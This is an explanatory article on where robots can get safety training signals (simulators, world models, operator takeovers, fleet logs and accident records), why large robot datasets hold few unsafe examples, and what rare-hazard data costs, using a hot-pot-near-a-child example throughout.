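# Simulation or Real-World Data: What Robots Should Learn Safety From

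## What is a safety training signal, and where can a robot get one?

In robot learning, a robot acquires its behaviour from data, whereas older industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed in advance. A learning robot runs a policy, a learned program that chooses the robot's next action based on what it senses and any instruction. Most of the training data shows how to complete a task. A safety training signal is any training data that indicates which states or actions are dangerous, or what to do instead. Developers can get it from simulated accidents, moments when a human operator takes control, logs of robots already at work, or records of accidents that involved no robot. These sources contain very different information, and developers have to decide how much to use each in training.

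The decision is becoming a practical one. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that around five million industrial robots are in use, most of them repeating a single task. It also cites a projection that about 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. It notes that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. How much those mistakes matter depends on what the robot is holding and who is standing next to it.

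### A pot of hot water and a small child

Suppose a home robot carries a pot of hot water from the stove to the table while a small child plays on the kitchen floor. Something similar happened at a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea, on 14 November 2026, according to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026). A serving robot was carrying hot short-rib soup along a corridor when a young boy walking towards it looked back for a moment and collided with it. The soup spilled onto his arm and gave him second-degree burns. His guardian argued that the restaurant should have covered the dishes or put the hot ones lower on the robot.

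To carry the pot safely, the home robot has to learn to do three things. It must recognise the hazard of an open vessel with hot contents near a person who may move without warning. It must predict the outcome, for instance that braking hard will send water over the rim, and roughly where the water will land. And it must choose a safer action, such as waiting, taking the long way round, or putting the pot down at the back of the counter and calling an adult. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care-home robot of 2036 that likewise detects hazards, generates hypothetical outcomes and then selects the safest plan. Data that help with one step may not help with another. A captioned photograph of a toddler reaching for a saucepan can help a robot recognise the hazard, but it contains no robot movement to copy or avoid.

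A hazard is a situation that can lead to injury or damage, whether or not it does, so the pot near the child is a hazard even when nothing happens. If the water slops over and misses the child, that is a near miss. If the robot stops halfway and the pot never reaches the table, that is a harmless task failure. If the robot swings the pot over the child's head but delivers it on time, most evaluations count that as a success. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that unsafe behaviour can persist in a robot that completes its tasks, so a rising success rate is not by itself evidence of safety.

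### How a robot learns to act

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts life as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, which developers then fine-tune to output robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t].$$

The observation $o_t$ consists of the camera images $I_t$, the verbal instruction $\ell_t$ and the robot's physical state $q_t$, such as its joint positions. Given $o_t$, the policy assigns probabilities to $A_t$, a short chunk of future actions. This design is appealing because knowledge from web data should carry over to physical control. For example, a model trained on many images of kitchens should have learned that steam indicates heat.

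The usual way to train a VLA is imitation learning, which means copying recorded actions. A person steers the robot remotely through a task, the system records what the robot saw and did, and training adjusts the policy until the recorded actions become as probable as possible. *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives the standard objective, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\theta$ the adjustable numbers inside the network and $H$ the length of the chunk:

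$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell_t)\right].$$

This takes a lot of recording. Kadam and Parsa report that $\pi_0$, one prominent VLA, was trained on about 10,000 hours of people operating robots remotely. They say developers supplement such data with simulation, video of people, and robots' own failed attempts.

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives a numerical reward $r^t$ at each step. Training pushes it towards behaviour with a higher expected total reward, $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A reward for getting the pot to the table teaches the robot only to get it there. Training accounts for danger only if somebody includes it, either as a penalty in the reward or as a separate cost function, which assigns each state or action a number measuring its danger.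 Constrained reinforcement learning uses a cost function and keeps the cost below a limit.

Developers increasingly combine the two methods. RECAP, one of the systems that Kadam and Parsa review, trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions, and estimates how much better than expected each action turned out. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. These are gains in task performance. The same approach could learn from judgements of danger, but only if the training data included them.

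### Why copying safe behaviour does not show where danger begins

Suppose every demonstration shows a careful adult carrying the pot in a wide arc around the child. The policy learns the arc, but the recordings don't show whether half the distance would also have been safe, or whether the adult was avoiding the child or a wet patch on the floor.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses a toy world to measure how much safe demonstrations leave unknown about what is forbidden. Each square in a five-by-five grid is either safe or forbidden, so there are $2^{25}$ (about 33.6 million) possible maps. One safe demonstration reduces the number of maps consistent with the evidence to 262,144. Four demonstrations reduce it to 256, or $2^8$, because the demonstrators never entered eight of the squares, and each of those could be either safe or forbidden.

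The researchers then inferred that if the demonstrator always takes the shortest permitted route, any shorter route must cross a forbidden square. Adding these unsafe routes to the data leaves 3 of the 256 maps, which no task in this grid can tell apart. This is a big improvement, but it depends on knowing what the demonstrator was trying to minimise, and on the demonstrator being fairly good at minimising it. In everyday tasks, such as carrying a pot across a kitchen, a person may not be minimising anything clear.

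*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from the self-driving car company Waymo, reports a related problem with real data. A driving policy trained only to imitate 30 million examples of expert driving, about 60 days' worth, would get stuck behind, or hit, a car parked on a narrow street. This was partly because small errors accumulate and carry the car into positions that no expert had been in. The recordings also contained no collisions, so the policy had no direct evidence that collisions were bad.

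To supply the missing evidence, they took recorded trajectories, shifted the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car's heading by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They kept the altered paths that hit other vehicles or left the road. Then they added about the simplest form of safety training signal, a penalty that grows with the overlap between the car's predicted outline and the outlines of everything around it.

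The best direct test so far suggests that VLAs' web knowledge does little to reduce their need for a safety training signal. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of scenes that call for the same movement but differ in what the movement means: handing a baby a toy or a knife, or putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. They fine-tuned VLAs only on the safe scene in each pair, then tested them on both. On a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the child, the policy completed the safe hand-over in 89% of trials and the unsafe one in 82%. Across five kinds of task, the averages were 46.0% and 39.6%. In simulation, further training on safe examples made the policies better at both the safe and the dangerous tasks.

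Some of the knowledge seems to be there already. When Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model only to judge the scenes, it flagged 93% of the cases that threatened a person and every fire hazard. They suspect that training on actions suppresses this knowledge or leaves it disconnected from movement. Adding an equal number of generated examples in which the robot backs away from the unsafe request cut the average unsafe completion rate on the real arm to 0.4%, with no loss on the safe tasks. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that look nearly alike, including the baby hand-over.

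### Hazards of force and hazards of meaning

An overlap penalty like Waymo's works because a collision is a matter of geometry, but geometry can't capture the danger of handing a knife to a baby. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose robots into contextual hazards, misalignment (behaviour that violates people's values even when the user means well) and adversarial actors who misuse or attack the robot. Within contextual hazards, it distinguishes physical safety, which covers collisions, from semantic safety, which covers cases like the knife.

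Physical safety, in their definition, means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe subset of physical states, which rules out collisions, dropped objects and excessive force on a person. Engineers can define that subset by positions, speeds and forces, and decades of control theory help keep a machine outside it. Semantic safety covers common-sense constraints that depend on what things are, and nobody can list them all in advance. Sinha and colleagues give examples of violations, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater.

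Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen assumes it won't mix bleach and ammonia, which produce toxic gas. Sinha and colleagues discuss this case under user intent, because the instruction leaves that expectation unspoken. Pouring ammonia into a bucket of bleach takes the same arm movement as pouring in water, and no force or collision sensor registers anything wrong. A training signal built from contact forces will therefore miss the danger, which depends on which liquids are mixed.

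Sinha and colleagues place the two kinds on a spectrum with two axes: how much the safety judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. The hot water example falls somewhere in the middle. The robot bumping into the child is a physical event, and the scald follows within about a second. But avoiding contact is only part of what the robot must learn, because the danger also depends on context. With cold water in it, the same pot on the same path would threaten little more than a wet floor, and an adult who sees the robot coming will usually step aside, whereas a toddler may reach up.

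### Five sources and five tests

A physics simulator is software that computes motion and contact from programmed physical rules. A world model serves a similar purpose, but it is a neural network trained largely on video to predict the next camera views after given actions. A takeover, which papers usually call an intervention, is when a human operator takes control from a running policy. Fleet logs are what deployed robots record as they work. They include incident logs, which contain the sensor data, actions and reports surrounding an accident, near miss, fault or takeover. Human accident records are injury reports, hospital data and videos of people getting hurt, mostly in accidents that don't involve robots.

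| Source | What it observes | Who supplies the label | Robot actions included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Exact positions, speeds and contacts, plus rendered images | A rule that an engineer writes and the simulator checks | Yes |
| World model | Predicted video or other predicted sensor data | Nobody by default; a person or another model must judge the prediction | Yes, as an input to the prediction |
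| Takeover | The robot's sensor data before and during the correction | The operator, by the act of seizing control | Yes, with the human's correction |
| Fleet logs | Sensor data, actions and faults from ordinary work | Automatic triggers, then human reviewers | Yes |
| Human accident records | Injuries, circumstances and sometimes video | Investigators, clinicians, or whoever wrote the report | Usually no |

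HazardArena's simulator labels how far a robot gets toward causing harm. It records an "attempt" when the robot's hand comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, a "commit" when it reaches the position just before irreversible harm, and a "success" when the harm is complete. When $\pi_0$ was trained on safe examples only, 61% of unsafe runs reached commit and 33% ended in success, so 28% reached commit without completing the harm. Chen and colleagues note that a slight misalignment or a failed grasp can be enough to cause this. A label that recorded only the final outcome would have counted these runs as safe.

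The Pocheon accident could in principle appear in every row of the table. The restaurant's security camera recorded the boy turning his head and the soup falling, so the footage is an accident record without motor commands. The robot's own log, if the maker kept one, would add sensor readings and the speed the controller commanded. Outsiders may never see such a log. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026), a Chinese article on liability for robot injuries, quotes the law professor Zheng Fei on how hard it is for victims to obtain operating logs that companies hold. A simulator could rerun the collision at a hundred different speeds, but somebody would first have to model the boy and the bowl of soup. A world model could generate video of what follows from the last frames before impact. If a waiter had grabbed the robot a second earlier, the result would have been a takeover, with no burn and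 no proof that one was coming.

We can compare the sources using five tests. The first is coverage, meaning what share of the hazards a robot will meet in use appear in its training data. Sinha and colleagues stress that coverage requires failures and rare or dangerous events as well as successes, not just more data. The second is realism, meaning how closely the images, forces and human behaviour in the data match those in an actual kitchen. For example, data collected with a soft mannequin can show roughly what a child looks like but not how a child runs.

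Label quality depends on whether a judgement of danger is correct and how precisely it identifies the cause. Chou and colleagues note that labelling a whole trajectory unsafe shows that at least one moment in it was bad, but not which one. Labels can also wrongly mark safe situations as dangerous, which teaches overcaution, meaning stopping, refusing or intervening when there is no real danger. The vision-language judge that detected every fire hazard in HazardArena also flagged a third of the safe scenes in that category.

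Cost includes money, computing, engineers' time and the hours of the people who operate robots or review recordings. The ethical questions are who bears the risk while the data are collected, whether they agreed to it, and what the recordings expose. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, recorded a woman on the toilet. They also observe that collecting data to teach robots to behave safely in dangerous situations may require putting people in danger. In the kitchen example, the person at risk is too young to consent.

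## Why do large robot datasets contain so few unsafe actions?

The largest public datasets of robot demonstrations contain thousands of hours of recordings. When they label outcomes at all, they usually mark only success or failure, so a policy can't learn from the labels whether anyone could have been hurt.

### What the main collections hold

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset collected by 50 people at 13 institutions, who operated the same model of robot arm in 564 settings and marked each recorded attempt, or episode, as successful or not. They gathered 76,000 successful episodes and about 16,000 unsuccessful ones, or roughly 17% of the total. The released dataset includes the unsuccessful episodes, but its official size excludes them. Later users may drop them altogether. For example, the version of DROID in *MolmoAct2* (2026) has 74,604 episodes, all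 marked successful.

A much larger collection, described in *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026), has far fewer failures. It contains over 80,000 hours of recordings from 56 Toyota robots at eight sites, and only 0.8% of the recorded sessions failed. In the 15,952 hours the team selected for training, 2,484 of about four million episodes (0.06%) carry a failure label, and the 5,025 hours they released publicly contain none. Filtering explains only part of the shortage, since failures were already rare in the raw recordings. One likely reason is that trained operators followed fixed sequences of short steps. An operator who fumbles a bottle and then picks it up may still have completed the step.

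Khazatsky and colleagues also give sizes for two older collections: Open X-Embodiment, which pools many earlier datasets, and RH20T, whose makers report 110,000 episodes because they count each camera's recording separately. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (AgiBot-World-Contributors, 2025) describes over a million episodes that people helped to verify. *RoboMIND* (2024) comes with 5,000 failed attempts. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents ABC-130K, a large set of two-armed demonstrations. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) gives a size for a new AgiBot World release from the robot maker AGIBOT, one part of which contains policies' own attempts, including failures, and human corrections. Dashes in the table mark figures missing from these works.

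| Collection | Size | How people gathered it | Failed episodes | What happened to the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 1.4 million episodes | Pooling of existing datasets | — | — |
| RH20T | 13,000 episodes | Remote steering of robot arms | — | — |
| DROID | 76,000 episodes, 350 hours | Remote steering of one model of arm | About 16,000 more | Labelled and released, but not counted in the size |
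| RoboMIND | — | Standardised collection on several kinds of robot | 5,000 | Released |
| AgiBot World | Over 1 million episodes | Standardised collection with human checks | — | — |
| AgiBot World 2026 | 20,700 episodes by July 2026 | Demonstrations, policy attempts and corrections | — | Released in one part |
| ABC-130K | 134,806 episodes, 3,553 hours | Remote steering of two arms | — | — |
| AIRoA MoMa, raw | 80,809 hours | Remote steering of mobile robots | 0.8% of sessions | Kept in the internal pool |
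| AIRoA MoMa, public | 1,184,259 episodes, 5,025 hours | Selection from the raw recordings | 0 | Filtered out |

People who didn't collect the data sometimes add the missing labels years later. *FailBench* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models judge whether a robot succeeded, uses clips from Open X-Embodiment that another project had scored from 1 to 5. *FailBench* treats 5 as success and 2 or 3 as failure, and leaves out 4 because those attempts nearly worked.

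### How dangerous moments disappear

The most obvious cause is that developers ask operators to succeed, because robots learn to be clumsy from clumsy demonstrations. Takanami and colleagues gave their operators proficiency training before they recorded any data.

Filters then remove much of the unsafe behavior that does get recorded. Takanami and colleagues rejected episodes with abrupt changes in joint position or an unusual duration for the task, and they monitored hesitation as a defect. These checks are reasonable ways to catch sensor faults and poor steering, but they would probably also flag the moments most useful for safety. An episode would look too long if a child ran into the kitchen and the operator held the robot still for twenty seconds, and the joint positions might change abruptly if the arm hit a shelf.

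Accidents are also expensive. Allshire and colleagues put the cost of their two-armed station at $8,000 and the cost of the robot used for AgiBot World at $30,000, so few laboratories will crash one on purpose. Some kinds of failure are so scarce that researchers create them artificially. *Robobench* (2025), a benchmark for the models that plan a robot's tasks, includes faulty plans made by taking correct ones and swapping in a wrong object, dropping a step or changing the order.

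Finally, the recordings show few people whom a robot could hurt. Khazatsky and colleagues count an operator appearing on camera as a mistake that their protocol should prevent. The operators in Takanami and colleagues' project worked from remote centres. Bystanders did wander into view, and the team blurred the 8.6% of videos in which a detector identified a person with high confidence. Blurring protects privacy, but it could hide warning signs like the one in the Pocheon accident, where a boy was looking back as he walked.

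These datasets do include hot things. Takanami and colleagues' training data includes 876 hours of robots heating items in a microwave and 70 hours of robots making coffee. But the outcome labels record only whether each step succeeded, so a policy can't learn from them which cups would have burned someone.

### Why more failures may not mean more danger

Missing the handle of the pot is a task failure. Tipping hot water towards the child is an unsafe action, and rushing past the child without spilling is a dangerous success. A dataset can contain thousands of missed handles without a single example of the other two.

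Some datasets consist mainly of failures. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) presents a dataset with 4,545 failures among 5,202 episodes. Many of these failures were presumably deliberate, because people were steering the robot in at least 4,338 of them. The annotations are for diagnosing and correcting failures, not for judging who was at risk.

In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) sorted 424 failed attempts by a policy into eight categories. The robot failed to grasp the object in 63% of them, attempted nothing in 23% and went for the wrong object in 5%. It dropped something while carrying it once. None of the categories refers to injury or damage, and dropping a cube would count the same as dropping a pot of boiling water.

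Episodes in which a robot completes its task dangerously are harder to find. *Eval-Actions* (2026) comes closest, with about 13,000 episodes from real robots. It deliberately includes poor-quality successes, some with repeated attempts, jitter or visible signs of collision. These examples are useful, but a score for how well the robot moved still doesn't show whether it scraped a table or narrowly missed a child.

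### Steering a robot away from its own failures

Even harmless failures can improve a policy. *RoboMIND* suggests using them to train failure detectors, salvaging their good segments, or treating them as negative examples. Zheng and colleagues' method, Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning (AFIL), uses negative examples while the robot generates its next movement.

Many VLAs generate a movement by starting with random numbers and cleaning them up over several steps, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. At each step, a network called the action generator predicts how to clean up the current numbers. AFIL changes this in three stages:

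1. A trained VLA attempts the tasks, and the developers save the attempts that fail. Nobody has to list the types of failure in advance.
2. The developers add a second action generator. One generator trains only on successes and the other only on failures, but both use the same vision-language model to interpret the scene. The addition makes the VLA about 13% larger.
3. At each clean-up step, both generators make a prediction, and the system subtracts a weighted version of the failure prediction from the success prediction.

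In symbols, $a^\eta$ is the partly cleaned movement at step $\eta$, $\epsilon_{\text{succ}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{fail}}$ are the two predictions of the noise in it, and the system uses

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\text{succ}}(a^\eta) - \hat{\lambda}\,\epsilon_{\text{fail}}(a^\eta), \qquad \hat{\lambda} = \alpha\left(1 - \cos(\epsilon_{\text{succ}}, \epsilon_{\text{fail}})\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when the predictions point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and a value of 1 worked best. At that value, the failure prediction gets a weight of 0.05 when the cosine is 0.95 and 0.8 when the cosine is 0.2.

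The strength of the push away from failure adapts during the task. When the robot reaches for the pot, successful and failed attempts look much the same, so pushing away from failure would also push the robot away from the handle. Once the pot starts to tilt, the two generators' predictions should diverge and the push should get stronger. The formula is a heuristic because its derivation assumes that the correction the success generator needs is roughly the difference between the two predictions.

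Zheng and colleagues tested AFIL on five simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and putting a spoon on a bowl. The average success rate rose from 56% with training on successes alone to 80% with the full method. Using a motion planner to correct some of the failed attempts, then adding the corrected versions to the training data, raised the average to 70%. This simpler step accounted for more than half of the gain. Subtracting the failure prediction with a fixed weight raised the average to 74%, and making the weight adaptive added the remaining six points.

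On a real arm picking up a yellow cube, the same trained model succeeded in 50% of 50 trials without the subtraction and 92% with it. The effect is large, but it comes from one task with five starting positions. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the underlying VLA already succeeded 96.9% of the time, and AFIL raised that to 98.4%.

All these figures measure whether the robot finished the job. Kim and colleagues argue that greater robustness is evidence of safety only when it is explicitly tied to reducing a hazard, and in these experiments it isn't. AFIL avoids whatever its developers label as failure. If the robot swings the pot over the child's head and delivers it, that episode goes to the success generator, and the policy learns to do it again. A missed grasp and a scald would also count equally as failures.

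Developers could instead sort episodes by danger without changing the mathematics, but they would need dangerous episodes to do so. The main simulated experiments used 1,500 failures. Using only 750 preserved most of the benefit on one task and half of it on another. That many failures are easy to collect when the robot is stacking cubes, but nobody can collect 750 real examples of a robot scalding someone.

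In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) use failures earlier, when the robot chooses a plan. Their system, VINE, has a planner that learns from successes and failures and a controller that learns only from successes. The planner proposes sequences of subgoals, predicts the scene after each subgoal, estimates the probability of reaching the goal before reaching a failure, and picks the most promising sequence. In a simulated plug-insertion task where 48% of the demonstrations had failed, VINE succeeded 61% of the time. The success rate was 50% for a version without the failure data and 48% for $\pi_0$, the VLA that VINE builds on.

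VINE might learn to move an obstacle before carrying the pot, whereas AFIL could adjust the carrying movement. But VINE normally plans once, before the robot moves. In one test, planning took about 28 seconds, which is long enough for a toddler to cross a kitchen.

Both teams found that training a single action generator on failures as well as successes works badly. When Zheng and colleagues trained one generator on all episodes, with the word "success" or "failure" in each instruction, it averaged 66% instead of 80%. When Park and colleagues trained $\pi_0$ on both kinds of episode with a reward label, its success rate on plug insertion fell from 48% to 30%. Failures seem to help only when training keeps them separate from the actions the robot should copy.

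### Are good demonstrations and general caution enough?

One could argue that robots don't need examples of unsafe actions, because a person can teach a robot the right way to carry a pot, and a general rule can make it stop when things look risky.

The objection has good support when it comes to completing tasks. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) let an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turn a few successful demonstrations into reusable skills and check the result of each step. Without further training, it reached 99.9% on LIBERO, slightly better than AFIL. But the agent also remembers what went wrong because, as they put it, "a failure teaches a condition, which keeps it from recurring". They use demonstrations partly because trial and error on a physical robot can trigger unsafe actions.

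One way to build in general caution is a safety shield, a fixed check that blocks any action that breaks set limits, whatever the policy predicts. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines such a shield with a learned model that predicts risk. In simulation, the task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher with the combination than with the shield alone. The shield can enforce limits such as those on joint angles and stopping distance, so the objection is partly right for many collisions.

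However, Zhong and colleagues exclude unmodelled payloads, sensor blind spots and non-rigid obstacles from any guarantee. A pot of hot water is an unmodelled payload unless somebody has added it to the shield's model. The designers could make the shield stricter, but Zhong and colleagues point out that a robot isn't useful if it is safe only because it constantly stops. In a small kitchen, a rule to stop whenever a child is within two metres would often prevent the robot from bringing the pot to the table, even if the water were cold.

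To relax that rule safely, the robot needs examples of times when passing near a child was fine and times when it wasn't. HazardArena supports this, since examples of backing away made its policies much safer but extra safe demonstrations did not.

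## How much real operation does it take to meet a rare hazard, and what does it cost?

Developers could collect real examples of danger by letting robots work and recording what happens. How long this takes depends on how rare the hazard is and how many robots are working.

### How long a fleet has to wait

Suppose a hazard occurs at a constant rate of $r$ events per robot-hour, and one event doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance of seeing no event in $T$ robot-hours is $e^{-rT}$, so the chance of seeing at least one is

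$$P(\text{at least one event}) = 1 - e^{-rT}.$$

For a 95% chance, $T$ must be $\ln(20)/r$, or about $3/r$. Running for only the average gap between events, $1/r$, gives a 63% chance.

Drug researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the "rule of 3": if none of $n$ patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper 95% limit on its risk is $3/n$. By the same rule, a fleet that has worked for 300,000 hours without scalding anyone might still scald someone as often as once every 100,000 hours.

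Suppose that once every 100,000 robot-hours, a child steps into the path of a robot carrying hot water. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day completes 8,000 robot-hours daily, so it would meet this hazard every 12.5 days on average. At that rate, collecting 1,000 examples would take about 34 years.

| Robots in the fleet | Average gap between events | Time for a 95% chance of one event | Average time for 1,000 examples |
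|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 years | 10 years | 3,400 years |
| 100 | 125 days | 1 year | 340 years |
| 1,000 | 12.5 days | 37.5 days | 34 years |
| 10,000 | 1.25 days | 3.75 days | 3.4 years |
| 100,000 | 1 working hour | 3 working hours | 125 days |

A university laboratory with ten robots would wait more than three years, on average, for one event. A company with 100,000 robots could collect a training set in four months, but about 1,000 children would have been in danger by then.

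The constant rate is also a simplification. Most homes have no toddler, and a child who runs at the robot once may well do it again. A fleet could therefore record many events from a few households, which would teach the policy less than the same number spread across many households.

### What self-driving cars showed about rare events

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Proving safety is a different goal from collecting training examples, but it runs into the same shortage of events. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If $R$ is the probability of completing a mile without a death and $C$ is the desired confidence, the number of death-free miles needed is

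$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}.$$

By this calculation, it would take 275 million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275 million miles is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the best case for injuries is 3.9 million miles, which the fleet could drive in two months.

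Fleets have grown well past 100 cars since then, and the calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before it drives. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses Bayesian statistics to include their prior confidence in the car's safety. In one example, this cuts the requirement from 275 million death-free miles to 69 million. Once deaths occur, however, the method requires more miles than Kalra and Paddock's.

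### Why a rare example is hard to learn from

Even when a fleet has recorded a dangerous event, the event may have little effect on training. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) names this problem and explains it mathematically. Each training step uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. Dangerous examples are so rare that most batches contain none, so if only those examples carry information about danger, the estimate becomes very noisy.

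Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that are dangerous. Liu and Feng compare the variance (a measure of noise) of the usual gradient estimate with that of an estimate that ignores the ordinary examples:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{all examples}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{Var}_{\text{dangerous only}}.$$

The result assumes that the gradients from ordinary examples cancel out on average, and that those from dangerous examples aren't systematically larger or smaller. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold roughly at the start of training, when a network's parameters are random. It may hold less well for a VLA, because training starts from an already trained vision-language model.

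If the child is in the robot's path for ten seconds every 100,000 hours, the dangerous moments make up one second in 36 million. Under the bound, using all the data then makes the variance at least 36 million times larger. Liu and Feng report that imbalances in driving data often exceed a million to one, whereas existing rebalancing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one. The problem also gets worse as a car or robot becomes safer, because it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

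One remedy is to train only on the dangerous moments, but someone has to decide which moments those are. In an earlier draft of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that crashes alone may not be enough, and that the network should also be trained on near misses, so that it can learn which actions prevent a crash and which don't. They add that the early part of a crash recording, before anything has gone wrong, may contain no useful information. For the robot with the pot, a good dataset would therefore include both spills and moments when it stopped in time, but leave out the uneventful walk from the stove.

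### Making rare hazards common in simulation

A simulator can produce the hazard as often as its developers like. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues measured how much testing this could save. They simulated traffic based on recordings of real drivers, then trained a program to make nearby cars do dangerous things at selected moments, such as cutting in. To train that program, they removed the uneventful moments and joined up the critical ones, which in one comparison discarded 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which kept every time step, made no progress there.

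In a basic highway simulation, estimating the crash rate to a set precision took 190 million tests in normal traffic and about 91,000 in the adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The team also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. Normal traffic would have required more than 20 million.

This gain is statistical, because Feng and colleagues estimated the same crash rate in the same simulated world with far fewer tests. The simulation included road layouts and moving vehicles but left out factors such as weather, so the method doesn't speed up the discovery of crashes caused by ice. The team used the method to test cars and left its use in training for future work.

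The adversarial traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common as in normal traffic, so the team had to correct for this. The correction is importance weighting. If a situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in real life and $q(x)$ in the simulator, each simulated case counts with weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose a child steps into the robot's path in one of every 10,000 real trips with the pot, and the simulator makes this happen in one of every ten. Each simulated trip with the child in the way gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If 1,000 simulated trips include 100 with the child in the way, and 20 of those end in a scald, the raw scald rate is 2%. The weighted rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or one scald in 50,000 trips. If the child appeared as rarely in simulation as in real operation, it would take about a million simulated trips to produce 20 scalds.

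The correction depends on how often children actually get in the way. If they do so once in 1,000 trips, the true rate is one scald in 5,000 trips, and if they do so once in 100,000, it is one in 500,000. More simulation can't show which frequency is right. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 real events, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. For a hazard that occurs once per 100,000 robot-hours, that means 9.6 million robot-hours, or more than three years for the fleet of 1,000. Developers need fewer hours if they measure something more common, such as how often children come within a metre of the robot, but they then need a model of how often such approaches turn dangerous.

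Importance weighting also fails for hazards that the simulator never produces. Feng and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a crash can really happen. If half of all real scalds happen because a child tugs on the robot's arm, and no simulated child ever does that, the estimated scald rate will be half the true rate. Running more simulations will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

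Real frequencies matter more for some lessons than for others. Once a child is directly under the pot, the safest action is the same no matter how rarely this happens, so developers can overrepresent the case in training without harm. If the child is playing two metres away, the best action depends on how likely the child is to run at the robot. A policy trained with one child in ten doing so will be overcautious if the real rate is one in 10,000.

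### What ordinary robot data costs

Published prices are for ordinary tasks, and they exclude different costs. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimate that labour for one usable hour of remotely steered demonstrations costs about $290 in North America. They assume a wage of $40 an hour, a quarter of episodes discarded, an extra 45% for supervision and quality review, and $0.30 per episode for processing. Other plausible assumptions give figures from $190 to $520. The estimate excludes robots, premises, set-up and operator training. A Chinese supplier quoted them about $117 an hour for a full service.

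Their alternative uses a coding agent to rebuild a task in simulation from one recording, and a video model to make the simulated footage look real. Setting up a task costs about $26, and each further episode costs $0.80. The first hour of data for a task costs $107 on average, including set-up. On five tasks, such as stacking cups and folding a towel, policies trained on this data succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations.

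Other comparisons use working time. *BioAgent-World* (2026) reports that 2,200 usable recordings took about three person-hours in simulation and 73.6 by remote steering. The simulation also needed 7.5 hours on eight graphics processors. *Zetta-RSR* (2026) reports 64 person-hours for 600 demonstrations containing 24 hours of data. Later, one operator could supervise four robots at once. Its developers didn't log the time spent preparing and debugging the simulator, which could be the largest part of the work for a new hazard.

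Simulated data can also be less useful per example. In *DREAM* (2026), about a third of the generated attempts passed the quality filters, and the developers judged a generated demonstration less useful than a human one. Counting set-up time, generating demonstrations became faster than recording them by remote steering after 73 demonstrations on one task and 168 on another.

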